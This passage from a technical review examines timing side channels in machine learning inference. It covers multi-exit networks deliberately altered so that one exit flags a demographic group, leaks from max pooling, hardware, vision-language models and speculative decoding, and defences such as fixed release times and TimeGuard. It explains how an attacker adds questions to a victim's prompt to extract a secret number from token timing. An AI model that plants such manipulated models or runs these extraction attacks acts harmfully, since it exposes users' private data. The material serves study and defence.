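A customer who looks only at accuracy and average speed would probably notice nothing. In eight of Tian and colleagues' ten settings, the speedup fell by less than 0.1 or rose, and separately trained clean networks differ from one another by a similar amount.

Comparing exit rates between groups reveals far more. In the network altered to detect white men, about 79 percent of their photographs stop at the designated exit, compared with 0.5 percent of everyone else's. If a customer sent 20 photographs of white men and 20 of other people, about 16 of the first 20 and probably none of the others would stop there. Exit rates also differ between groups in clean networks, but much less. At the exit that best separated the groups in the clean network, the shares were roughly 16 and 5 percent.

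It is hard to know which groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as male or female and smiling or not, give 20 groups defined by one trait and 180 defined by two. A difference as large as the one for white men would still be detectable among 200 comparisons, given a few dozen labelled photographs per group. But the company can pick an attribute the customer has no labels for, such as a logo in the background or the camera that took the picture.

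Comparing the network with a clean one would help distinguish manipulation from ordinary differences between groups, since two clean networks trained on the same data should differ little in how they treat most groups. But a customer who buys a ready-made model seldom has a clean version, and training one would remove much of the reason for buying.

A customer who can read every exit's probabilities might detect the attack without any labels for the attribute. In an altered ten-class network, early exits should often classify inputs with the attribute correctly but with a confidence of around 0.4, because the attacker trained them on smoothed labels for those inputs. The customer could collect images that an early exit classifies correctly with unusually low confidence and look for what they have in common. The attacker could make this harder by varying the amount of smoothing.

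Akinsanya proposes Composite Inter-Attribute Variance, a measure of how much a network's confidence differs between attributes, and a system that monitors a running model for timing leaks. The measure needs a list of attributes to compare, so it would miss an attribute that nobody thought to include.

Tian and colleagues mention two other options, inspecting the model's weights before deployment and retraining it on trusted data, but they tested neither. Retraining seems promising because training on ordinary labels would raise confidence again at the exits where the attacker suppressed it. To retrain the model, the customer would need suitable data and the right to modify it.

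### Two ways to hide the exit

If a customer can't rule out manipulation, another approach is to stop response times from revealing the exit. Tian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on CIFAR-10, with grey images as the target.

In the randomised version, a query that reaches the confidence threshold stops only with probability *p* and otherwise continues to the next exit. The attack's F1 fell as *p* fell, but so did the speedup, because queries that could have stopped kept running. Even with a lower F1, the company can remain fairly sure about each image it flags, unless many more ordinary images now stop at the designated exit. With *p* at 0.5, about half of the grey images that would have stopped there continue past it, so recall drops from 85 to about 42 percent, but the other half still stop there.

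The other method adds a random amount of useless computation after a query stops. Tian and colleagues tested this only in simulation, by adding the absolute value of a Gaussian random number to each response time. They raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.001, which is 1 millisecond if the unit is seconds. F1 and speedup again fell together. At the highest setting, the average added delay would be about 0.8 milliseconds. The full VGG-16 takes 1.96 milliseconds on their graphics card, and early exits save a little over half of that, so the delay would cancel most of the saving.

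Delays of this size would be much less effective at hiding the exits inside SGX, the setting where the company can't see the inputs. Neighbouring exits there are at least 2.22 milliseconds apart, and a random delay with this distribution exceeds that gap less than 3 percent of the time, so hiding the exits would take much longer delays.

Even equal response times may not hide the exit from someone who controls the machine. The attack in *GATEBLEED*, which relies on the processor's matrix unit, identified the exit correctly in 99.7 percent of 20,000 trials, although the early and full paths took almost exactly the same time. Dummy computation that stands in for skipped layers would therefore have to use the same parts of the processor as those layers.

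### Who could carry this out

The cloud company in Tian and colleagues' scenario has everything it needs for the attack, including public datasets with labelled examples of most attributes. Recording response times is a normal part of running a service, so the measurement would not look suspicious.

If only a contract stops the company from looking at the data, it could read the inputs directly instead of planting a leak, although timing would leave less evidence of a breach. The attack makes most sense when hardware keeps the data hidden from the company. A trusted execution environment can prove to a customer which program is running, but not that the model's weights are harmless. Customers can protect themselves by supplying their own model or getting one from a source that has no access to the response times.

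An eavesdropper on the internet would gain much less from the same model. With a single measurement over Akinsanya and Brennan's connection to Google Cloud, the eavesdropper could hardly distinguish exit 4 of the six-exit VGG-16 from exit 5 if the model ran on the graphics card, but would be right about 84 percent of the time if it ran inside SGX.

A dishonest participant in federated learning has to influence the joint model despite everyone else's training, and then time other people's queries. It could time a victim's queries from the same network if the partners run the finished model as a shared online service. But if the partners are hospitals that each run the model on their own machines, the participant never sees the response times for anyone else's patients.

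## Timing differences in networks without early exits

A network without early exits can still take longer on some inputs than on others. Its layers always run in the same order, but the work can vary inside a layer, in the hardware, or in the steps before and after the network. The resulting differences range from microseconds to tens of seconds, so some are easier to exploit than others.

### A branch inside max pooling

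Many image networks use max pooling to shrink the image between convolutional layers. A small window slides over the values, and the layer keeps only the largest value at each position. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) found that the time max pooling takes in PyTorch, a popular neural network library, depends on the image.

When PyTorch runs max pooling on a CPU, it reads the values in each window one by one and updates a stored maximum whenever it finds a larger value. A 3×3 window whose values rise from first to last needs nine updates, while one that starts with its largest value needs only one. If the nine values are all different and in random order, the average number of updates is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9, or about 2.8.

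To locate the leak, the researchers built a small network with six convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers. In each of several runs, they timed images from every CIFAR-10 class and took the median time for each class. They counted two classes as distinguishable if the same class was slower in clearly more than half of the runs. Of the 45 possible pairs, 43 were distinguishable by total time.

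They then timed each layer separately. The timings of the two max-pooling layers distinguished 45 and 44 pairs. When the researchers replaced these layers with average pooling, which has no such branch, the new layers' timings distinguished fewer than half of the pairs.

The test is lenient, because a pair passes if the number of runs in which one class is slower differs from half the total by two or more. With 20 runs, about 23 of the 45 pairs would pass by chance. In a second version of the network, an average of 21 pairs passed for the convolutional layers and 19 for the fully connected layers, which may be just noise. The max-pooling results are far too high to be explained by noise.

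Shukla and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess an image's class from response times, and it was right 99.35 percent of the time. But each guess used 50,000 measurements, 500 for each of 100 images of the same class, while an attacker gets only one measurement from a victim who sends a single photograph.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise particular images instead of classes. The dataset contained 1,000 sets of 100 images for each class, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class, so the same images must have appeared in many sets. The leak is probably much weaker in a more realistic attack. Akinsanya and Brennan's ordinary AlexNet and VGG-16 also contain max pooling, but timing them worked no better than guessing.

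The researchers' fix removes the branch. For each value in a window, the new code puts the value and the current maximum into a two-element array, then uses the result of comparing them, 0 or 1, to select which to keep. Every window then needs the same number of updates. With this code, the max-pooling layers' timings distinguished 25 and 16 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 12 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When two values tie for the maximum, the new code records the position of the last one, while the old code recorded the first. This doesn't change the layer's output, but training uses the recorded positions.

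Shukla and colleagues also claim that the leak defeats differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the model. They trained a network this way and timed it on 1,000 images outside its training data. A classifier trained on those times identified the images' classes with 99.25 percent accuracy. After the researchers added those images to the training data and updated the network, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 82.32 percent.

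They treat the drop as evidence of membership, but any further training changes a network's weights, which could change its timing. They report no control that updated the network with 1,000 different images, which would have shown whether membership made the difference. When they added only some of the images, the accuracy fell by at least 10 points, but the drop didn't grow with the number of images they added. Also, differential privacy mainly limits what an attacker can learn about one example, and gives much weaker protection to 1,000 examples taken together.

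In January 2022, the researchers reported the max-pooling leak to Meta, which develops PyTorch. Meta replied that the issue was valid and that its team might make changes, but it paid no reward.

### Discarding overlapping boxes

The extra work can also come after the network has finished. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture, but it usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It discards boxes with low confidence, keeps the most confident of the rest, deletes every box that overlaps that one too much, and repeats with the boxes that remain.

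The number of comparisons depends on the picture. If 100 boxes pass the confidence test and all of them surround one object, the step compares the best box with the other 99 and deletes those 99. If none of the 100 boxes overlap, it needs 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 comparisons.

*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes an attack that uses the running time of this step in YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. The attacker gradually alters an image to hide the objects in it. Many small alterations leave the detector's output unchanged, but the running time can indicate that fewer boxes are passing the confidence test, so the attacker can tell that the alterations are working. Someone who timed another user's query might learn roughly how crowded the picture is, which would matter for a service that analyses security camera footage.

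### Hardware that skips zeros

Many networks set negative values to zero between layers. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some processors save time and energy by skipping those multiplications. On these processors, a network runs faster on inputs that produce more zeros, even though the network and its software specify the same operations for every input.

In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) use this effect to infer data that the attacker never sends. In many commercial services, the caller supplies little more than an identifier, such as a patient number, and the server looks up private details before running the model. The caller receives only the model's answer, but the private details affect the number of zeros inside the network and therefore the response time. In Texas hospital records, for example, one surgical procedure produced 4 percent more zeros than another,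 and the model ran faster on it.

The attacker first sends identifiers whose private details they already know, then trains a classifier on the response times, the model's answers, and any details that aren't secret. The researchers tested the attack on Intel processors, including the matrix unit that GATEBLEED also exploits, and on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. The table shows the results on the A100.

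| Data | Hidden attribute | Possible values | Guessing | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Surgical procedure | 10 | 10% | 70.3% |
| Census records | Marital status | 5 | 20% | 45.2% |
| Abdominal scans | Organ | 11 | 9.1% | 25.1% |

On the Intel hardware, accuracy for surgical procedures was about 61 percent. The guessing rates in the table assume that all values are equally common. If one procedure accounts for a large share of the records, an attacker who always guesses that procedure would also be right more than 10 percent of the time.

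Asher and colleagues highlight an advantage of up to 98.87 percentage points over guessing, but this applies only to the value that was easiest to infer. Caesarean section was one of the easiest procedures to identify. If the attacker already knows the patient's sex and age, a classifier could often recognise a caesarean without timing data. Comparing the attack with the same classifier without response times would show how much the timing adds.

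The researchers also argue that the attack works over the internet, because response times for different values differ by 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, about a hundred times more than in some earlier remote attacks. On a 3-gigahertz processor, 30,000 cycles take 10 microseconds. By Li and colleagues' formula, detecting that difference through the 1.1 milliseconds of noise on Akinsanya and Brennan's internet connection would take about 93,000 queries per identifier. The attacker can repeat their own queries, but a service would probably notice that many, and looking up each record in the database would add more timing noise.

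Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings. They said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks and recommended defences in software.

### Images cut into patches

Timing differences are far larger in some vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Older models such as LLaVA 1.5 resize every image to the same square, so they do about the same work on each. Newer ones keep more detail by cutting the image into a grid of patches that suits its shape. They also process a small version of the whole image, so a grid of *m* by *n* patches requires

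*mn* + 1

patches in total. A tall image that needs a 1×2 grid has three patches, and a square image that needs a 2×2 grid has five.

Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, timed image processing on a desktop computer with an Intel processor. LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds to process a tall or wide image and about 110 seconds for a square one. The ranges didn't overlap, so one measurement was enough to tell the two groups apart. On a faster AMD processor, the times were 18 and 29 seconds. Qwen2-VL took about 60 percent longer on square images than on rectangular ones, while LLaVA 1.5 took nearly the same time on both.

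Response time revealed almost nothing about what an image showed. Among square images of the same size, average times ranged only from 107.4 seconds for random noise to 110.5 for imitation X-rays. Hadad and Guri therefore also counted cache misses, the times when the processor failed to find data in its small, fast cache memory. Images with more visual detail caused more cache misses.

Using both measurements, a simple classifier sorted images into four categories with 84 percent accuracy. Two categories were tall and two were square, so timing alone could not have exceeded 50 percent. The cache measurement didn't work on the AMD computer, probably because its cache is more than twice as large.

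The researchers generated all the images with software and assigned each category a shape. Real X-rays and documents vary more in shape and content, so the 84 percent probably overstates what an attacker could learn from them. The attacker also runs a program on the victim's computer, under the victim's account. On an ordinary desktop, such a program can often open the victim's files, including the image itself. The attack matters more where the operating system keeps programs away from each other's files but lets them observe how busy the processor is.

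### Answer length and time per token

For language models, the biggest cause of differences in response time is the length of the answer. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the network. If the first token takes time *T*₁ and each later one takes an average of *t*, an answer of *n* tokens takes about

*T* = *T*₁ + (*n* − 1)*t*.

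Suppose the first token takes 0.5 seconds and each later token takes 20 milliseconds. An answer of 101 tokens takes 2.5 seconds, and one of 301 tokens takes 6.5 seconds. Cutting the time per later token by 10 percent would shorten the 101-token answer by only 0.2 seconds. Someone who measures only the total time therefore learns mostly how long the answer is.

The length of a response can itself be sensitive. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research in which an attacker estimated the number of tokens from the total time. In a translation service, this can reveal the target language, because the same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others. But length doesn't show how difficult each token was to produce. A one-word answer to a difficult question can arrive much sooner than a long list of simple facts.

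The time per token is a closer equivalent of exit depth. It hardly varies with the text in an ordinary language model, because every token goes through the same layers, but it does vary when the service uses a method that uses less computation on easy tokens. Many services also stream their answers, sending tokens to the user as soon as they are ready, so an eavesdropper can measure the gaps between packets. A single answer may provide hundreds of these measurements, while the victim of an attack on an image classifier usually provides just one.

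Response speed can vary for reasons other than the difficulty of the input. For example, *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that with prompt caching, a fast response can reveal what other users sent earlier.

### How speculative decoding makes easy text faster

Speculative decoding is a common way to make language models faster. It works because a large model can check several proposed tokens in one pass, in about the time it needs to generate one. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens. The large model checks them, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. The small model continues from there.

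Suppose the small model drafts *k* tokens per round and the large model accepts each with probability *a*, independently of the others. If the large model also adds a token of its own when it accepts the whole draft, the average number of tokens per round is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ.

With five drafted tokens, this gives 4.7 tokens per round when *a* is 0.9 and 2.0 when *a* is 0.5. If a round takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes an average of 10.7 milliseconds for the more predictable text and 25.4 milliseconds for the less predictable text.

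The small model thus plays a similar role to an early exit, because text it can predict needs fewer passes through the large model. The answer arrives in fast and slow stretches, and their pattern depends on its text.

### Recognising conversations from their rhythm

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that an eavesdropper could use packet timing to learn about encrypted conversations. They began with five publicly available methods for faster inference, including speculative decoding. In the simplest test, the victim asked for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order. They limited every answer to 150 tokens so that its length would not reveal the prompt. The attacker had sent the prompts 100 times beforehand and fitted Gaussian mixtures to the gaps between packets. The attacker then checked which mixture better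 matched the victim's traffic, and could identify the prompt almost every time.

A more realistic test used conversations about either medical symptoms or programming. After ten messages, the attacker identified the topic in 89.5 to 99.8 percent of conversations, depending on the inference method. Accuracy was lower after a single answer, because it provides fewer measurements.

Carlini and Nasr then tested commercial models, whose inference methods were secret. They compared how quickly several versions of GPT-4 produced 100 tokens for easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to find prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A preview of the next version was about 10 percent faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast. OpenAI had apparently introduced some method that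 adapts to difficulty, though the experiment couldn't show which one.

With GPT-3.5, the attacker could tell 94.7 percent of the time whether the victim had asked for ordered or random numbers. With Claude 3 Opus, the success rate was at first only 60 percent because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. The gaps between packets therefore no longer matched the gaps between tokens. But each token added about 150 bytes, so the attacker could estimate the number of tokens in a packet from its size. After this correction, the attacker was right every time.

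The researchers also attacked the ChatGPT website with a small neural network that received the times and sizes of the packets. Given stories in ten languages, it identified the language 49 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 48 percent with GPT-4o, while guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. For medical and programming questions, it identified the topic 79 and 82 percent of the time. For the topic test, the researchers used only 40 different questions and sent each one 20 times. If the same questions appeared in both the training and test data, the network could have recognised individual questions instead of the topic.

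A timing profile can also go out of date. Over a month, the attack remained effective against two Claude models but gradually became less accurate against GPT-4. Against GPT-3.5, it worked well at first, but its accuracy then suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. These models are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current services leak.

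### Asking a question only the large model can answer

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn much more. Carlini and Nasr imagine a company whose app sends the user's private text to someone else's language model. The company writes part of the prompt and can time the response, but it can't see the private text or the answer.

In one test, the attacker tried to find the first digit of a secret number between 1 and 1,000 in the prompt. The attacker added a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number began with 7. If the small model answers correctly, the large model accepts its first token, and the next one often follows immediately. If the small model is wrong, the large model rejects the draft and the second token takes longer.

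The attack works best with a question that the large model can answer and the small one can't. With a plainly worded question, the timing revealed the right answer 56.2 percent of the time. GPT-4o then rephrased the question repeatedly, and the versions that worked best were kept. The final wording was so awkward that the small model always answered "no", while the large model was nearly always correct. A slow second token therefore meant "yes", and the success rate rose to 97.2 percent. A pair of larger models reached 99.3 percent.

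To find one digit, the attacker may have to try all nine possibilities. If errors are independent, the chance that all nine results are correct is 0.972⁹, or about 77 percent. Rewording and repeating the questions would correct many of the mistakes. The attack would be harder on a commercial service, because Carlini and Nasr ran both models themselves and could test how often the two disagreed.

Speculative decoding also gives attackers a way to slow a service down. *Speedbumps* (2026) describes prompts designed to make the large model reject more of the small model's drafts. The service then loses some of the speed it gained from drafting, just as a multi-exit network can lose the speed it gained from early exits when an attack pushes every query to the last exit.

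### Packet sizes reveal more than packet times

When a server sends all the tokens from one round of speculative decoding together, the packet size roughly shows how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. This side channel is separate from timing and more reliable, because network delays don't change packet size.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) compared packet sizes and packet times as side channels on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, running on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The victim sent one of 50 medical questions, and the attacker had recorded 30 answers to each question in advance. The attacker identified the question 77.6 percent of the time from packet sizes and 14.4 percent of the time from packet times alone, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

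These results used a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, the model gives more varied answers to the same question, and the success rates fell to 24 percent for sizes and 4.8 percent for times. The attack therefore depends heavily on the model repeating nearly the same answer. Wei and colleagues also report that timing accuracy fell to 6.4 percent when they simulated a busy server with random delays.

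The timing result is much lower than Carlini and Nasr's, partly because the attacker had to choose among 50 questions instead of two. The attacker doesn't always need to know the possible questions in advance. In a test of three other speculative decoding methods, Wei and colleagues trained the attack on questions about 50 common diseases without using any of the victim's questions. The attack identified a disease with similar symptoms 23 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick from the list. That test relied on packet sizes, so it doesn't show that timing alone could do the same.

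McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 commercial models in 2025. Their attacker tried to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from thousands of unrelated ones. They trained three kinds of classifier on packet times, packet sizes or both, and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing scores about 50. The table shows the best score among the three classifiers for five of the models.

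| Model and provider | Tokens per packet | Times only | Sizes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 85.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |

Across all 28 models, the three classifiers averaged 70 to 72 percent with times alone and 93 to 97 percent with sizes alone. Times were relatively more useful for services that sent several tokens in each packet, which makes the sizes harder to interpret.

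The results from timing data alone don't show how much the computation per token varied. Two of the classifiers received a list of the time gaps between packets, padded with zeros when an answer was short, so the list also revealed how many packets the answer contained. If answers about money laundering have a typical length, a classifier could detect them even if the model spent the same time on every token.

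McDonald and Bar Or also estimate how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they project that the attacker could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without any false alarms. For several of the other models, they project that when the attacker finds a tenth of those conversations, only 2.3 percent of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce that figure. A projection of no false alarms therefore seems to mean only that none occurred in a test of about that size. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 800, in which case fewer than 1 percent of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

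The researchers informed the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each streamed packet. This makes packet sizes less informative but leaves the times between packets unchanged. Carlini and Nasr had reported their timing attack to OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024.

### Language models that exit early

A language model can also have early exits, with the exit chosen separately for each token. The time per token would then depend directly on exit depth. No arXiv preprint appears to describe an attack that recovers exit depth from a deployed language model.

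One reason may be that recent models offer few opportunities to exit early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how many layers several models could skip without losing more than about 5 percentage points of accuracy. They compared each layer's output with the last layer's and let the model stop once the two were similar enough. A real service can't make that comparison without running every layer, so these figures should be close to the best it could achieve with models not trained for early exits.

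| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge | Layers skipped, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The Llama 3 model has 32 layers, so skipping 0.18 percent of them saves about one layer for every 17 tokens. An eavesdropper would struggle to detect that over a network, and a provider would gain almost nothing from it. Newer models could generally skip a smaller share of their layers than Llama 2, which Wei, Du and colleagues attribute to better training that leaves less redundancy between layers. The main exception, gpt-oss, could skip 7 percent of its layers on general knowledge questions.

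These figures don't rule out a future leak. The researchers found more potential for early exits in models with over 20 billion parameters, and other teams have made exits more effective by training models to use them. Carlini and Nasr also expect mixture of depths, a design that skips layers for some tokens, to be vulnerable, but they had no public implementation to test. If a provider adopted either approach, each answer would give an eavesdropper many measurements of depth. These would be harder to interpret because the server would usually process the victim's tokens in a batch with other people's.

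## Defences and what they cost

An owner can defend a multi-exit network against timing attacks by making all answers take equally long or by making their times less precise. The owner can also change which inputs stop early, so that the exit reveals less about the input. Depending on the defence, the network loses anything from a few tenths of a percentage point of accuracy to all the computation that early exits save. Branch-free code, which fixed the leak in max pooling, doesn't help here because the early exit is itself the branch that saves the work.

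### Running every layer or holding back the answer

The simplest defence is to run every query through the whole network. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' multi-exit VGG-16 needs 0.3125 billion operations per image on average, compared with 0.6283 billion for the ordinary VGG-16. Running all the layers therefore doubles the computation and leaves the exits with no purpose. Mixture-of-experts models would slow down even more. According to *GATEBLEED*, running all 16 experts in a model that normally runs 2 would take up to 8 times as long.

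Alternatively, the server can stop at the usual exit and hold the answer until the deepest exit would have produced one. This loses only the saving in latency, because the average computation stays at 0.3125 billion operations and the server can process other queries in the meantime.

Li and colleagues do not distinguish between delaying every answer to the maximum time and passing every input through all the layers. But they say the method suits devices that need to save energy, not those that need fast answers, which makes sense only if the device waits without computing.

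The release time needs a safety margin. On Tian and colleagues' graphics card, exit 5 of the VGG-16 takes 1.96 milliseconds on average. If those times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds, a release time of 2.00 milliseconds would be too early for about 2 percent of the exit's answers, and every late answer would reveal which exit it came from. Moving the release to 2.10 milliseconds would eliminate almost all late answers on a lightly loaded machine. On a busy server, the margin also has to cover queues, which can delay an answer by much more.

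Delaying answers works against someone who times them from outside, but a cloud operator could still see when the processor stops working on a query. A client can also look in the answer itself for clues about which exit produced it. In BranchyNet, an answer with a confidence below the threshold can only have come from the last exit. Li and colleagues' attacker guessed exits from the class probabilities, which slightly improved membership inference against networks with two exits but made it worse against networks with more. Returning only the predicted class would remove this clue.

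Equal response times would also cause false positives in Dong and colleagues' test for copied models. The test flags a model as a copy if it takes nearly its maximum time on the fingerprint images. A service that always takes the maximum time would look like a copy of any multi-exit network. The owner could catch this error by checking whether ordinary images take just as long.

### Releasing answers at a few fixed times

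A server can keep some of the speed by releasing answers at a few fixed times. With *k* release times, an observer sees one of *k* possible outcomes, so one query leaks at most

log₂ *k* bits.

An attacker learns nothing more by repeating an input, because its answer is always released after the same delay. But the limit on leakage applies to each input separately, so ten related photographs could leak up to ten times as much as one.

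Suppose the VGG-16's server releases answers from exits 0, 1 and 2 after 1.10 milliseconds and answers from the other three exits after 2.10. If queries use the six exits equally often, the results are:

| Release | Average response time (ms) | Information about the exit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.19 | 2.58 |
| At 1.10 or 2.10 ms | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Always at 2.10 ms | 2.10 | 0 |

Two release times keep a little over half of the latency saving. They also hide the number of exits, since an attacker who clusters the response times would find two groups instead of six.

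The remaining bit of information can still be sensitive. Tian and colleagues trained a network to send photographs of white men, 14.5 percent of the dataset, to one designated exit. Suppose each answer is released at one of two times, and the slow group contains all photographs of white men and half of all other photographs. A slow answer would raise the probability that a photograph shows a white man only from 14.5 to about 25 percent, but a fast answer would rule it out. Unlike searching for manipulated exit rates, using two release times doesn't require the customer to guess which attribute the attacker chose.

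### TimeGuard's fixed delays

Random delays make response times less precise, as batching does, but a client can usually average them away. Li and colleagues designed a defence called TimeGuard to prevent this. It gives each input a delay that looks random but never changes:

1. The server computes a hash of the input, a short code that depends on its contents. It uses a standard function called SHA-512 for records and a software library called ImageHash for pictures.
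2. It combines the hash with a secret seed and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. It runs the network and notes *t*, the normal response time of the exit where the input stops.
4. It draws a number *I* from a bell curve with mean *t* and standard deviation *σ*.
5. It releases the answer at time *t* + |*t* − *I*|.

The added delay, |*t* − *I*|, follows the positive half of a bell curve. Short delays are the most common, and the average is about 0.8*σ*.

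If the server drew a new delay for every query, a client could quickly average the delays out. With exits 3 milliseconds apart and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds, Li and colleagues' formula for the number of repeats gives eight queries per input. If the delays came from only half of that bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 milliseconds and three queries would be enough. With TimeGuard, the same input always produces the same hash and therefore the same delay, so averaging removes the network noise but not the delay. The server has to keep the same seed, because each new seed would give the client another independent measurement of the same input.

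Li and colleagues tested TimeGuard on a WideResNet-32 trained on Tiny ImageNet and a fully connected network trained on Purchases. As *σ* increased, their hybrid membership attack became less successful and the average response time rose. They recommend the value of *σ* at which the hybrid attack does no better than the ordinary attack, which doesn't use the exit. They say that TimeGuard mitigates the new attacks "perfectly".

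It is too lenient to call a defence successful because it reduces the hybrid attack to the level of the ordinary attack. Wrong exit indices mislead the hybrid attack, so it can fall to that level while the response times still reveal a lot. An attacker who trained the attack model on similarly delayed times would probably do better. Li and colleagues tested only one version of the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, the version that delays every answer to the maximum.

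### What an early answer gives away

TimeGuard can only delay answers, so an answer that arrives before exit 1's normal response time must have come from exit 0. More generally, an answer that arrives before a given exit's normal response time cannot have come from that exit or any deeper one.

With exits 3 milliseconds apart and a *σ* of 3 milliseconds, the added delay is shorter than the gap 68 percent of the time, so an attacker can identify that share of exit 0's answers with certainty. In a network with two equally used exits, an attacker who assigns the rest to exit 1 would be right 84 percent of the time. Network noise blurs the boundary between exits, but a client can average it out over repeated queries because the added delay doesn't change.

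Fixed release times hide which exit was used better for the same slowdown. The table compares the two defences for a network with six equally used exits, 3 milliseconds apart, and no other noise. The last column shows how much one response time reveals, on average, about which exit was used.

| Defence | Average added delay (ms) | Information about the exit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.6 |
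| Three release times | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| TimeGuard, *σ* = 3 ms | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Two release times | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| TimeGuard, *σ* = 3.8 ms | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| One release time | 7.5 | 0 |
| TimeGuard, *σ* = 9.4 ms | 7.5 | 0.6 |

Restricting responses to three release times delays them less and leaks less information than TimeGuard with a *σ* of 3 milliseconds. At an average delay of 7.5 milliseconds, TimeGuard still leaks 0.6 bit, while a single release time leaks nothing.

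If most queries left at exit 0, a single release time would delay most answers by 15 milliseconds. The owner could avoid this by giving exit 0 its own release time and the other exits a shared one, but observers could then always tell when an answer came from exit 0.

### Slightly altered copies

TimeGuard gives the same input the same delay, but an attacker can send several nearly identical inputs. Changing even one character produces a completely different SHA-512 hash, so the attacker could change one minor purchase in a shopping record and get a new delay, while the network would probably still stop at the same exit.

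The fastest answer among several copies is the most useful because it had the shortest added delay. With the same gap and *σ* of 3 milliseconds, the fastest of five copies has an added delay of less than 3 milliseconds 99.7 percent of the time. The attacker can then identify the exit, because the response time falls between the normal time of that exit and that of the next one. The method fails if some of the changes move the record to a different exit, but the attacker can make the changes smaller or try others.

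ImageHash makes it harder to get new delays by altering a picture. It gives similar pictures the same or nearly the same hash, so changing a few pixels may not change the delay. But only the seed is secret, so an attacker who knows which hash function the server uses can also compute the hashes. The attacker can then crop the picture slightly or adjust its contrast until the hash changes, and repeat this to collect as many delays as needed.

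Another leak arises if an attacker alters a picture so that its hash stays the same but the network becomes less confident and uses a deeper exit. Both pictures get the same added delay, so the difference between their response times equals the time between the two exits. If the altered picture runs through the whole network, as Dong and colleagues' fingerprint images do, the difference shows how far from the end the original stopped.

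All of this requires a copy of the victim's input, which an eavesdropper usually doesn't have. TimeGuard therefore protects other users' queries better than it prevents membership inference, the attack Li and colleagues designed it to stop.

### Giving each class its own threshold

Kannan and colleagues instead make the exit less informative. They designed two exit policies for a sensor that contacts a server only when the first exit isn't confident enough. The policies should also help against someone who measures response times, because they change where the query stops. Neither policy requires retraining the network.

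Per-Class Exiting (PCE) uses a separate confidence threshold for each class. At each exit, the network applies the threshold for the class that currently has the highest probability. The owner decides what share of inputs should stop at the first exit, for example half, and uses held-out examples to find the thresholds that stop that share of every class there. In the speech network that stopped early more often for "on" than for "off", PCE would raise the threshold for "on" and lower the one for "off".

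PCE is deterministic, so the same input always stops at the same exit. Confidence-Guided Randomness (CGR) adds chance. If *ρ* is the share of inputs that should stop early and *α* measures how closely CGR follows PCE, the probability of stopping is

- *α* + *ρ*(1 − *α*) if PCE would stop, and
- *ρ*(1 − *α*) if PCE would continue.

With *ρ* and *α* both at 0.5, these probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. Each time the network predicts the same class twice in a row, CGR multiplies *α* by 0.9. When the prediction changes, CGR doubles *α*, up to a maximum of 0.5. Ten repeated predictions reduce *α* from 0.5 to about 0.17, which changes the probabilities to 59 and 41 percent. CGR therefore acts more randomly during a long run of similar readings, when an eavesdropper would otherwise learn the most. It also fixes how many inputs stop at each exit within windows of 5 to 20 inputs.

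Kannan and colleagues tested the policies on ten tasks. The table shows the averages for networks that measure confidence by the highest class probability, followed by two results for handwritten digits. For the shifted digits, they kept the same network and thresholds but used pictures that had been processed differently.

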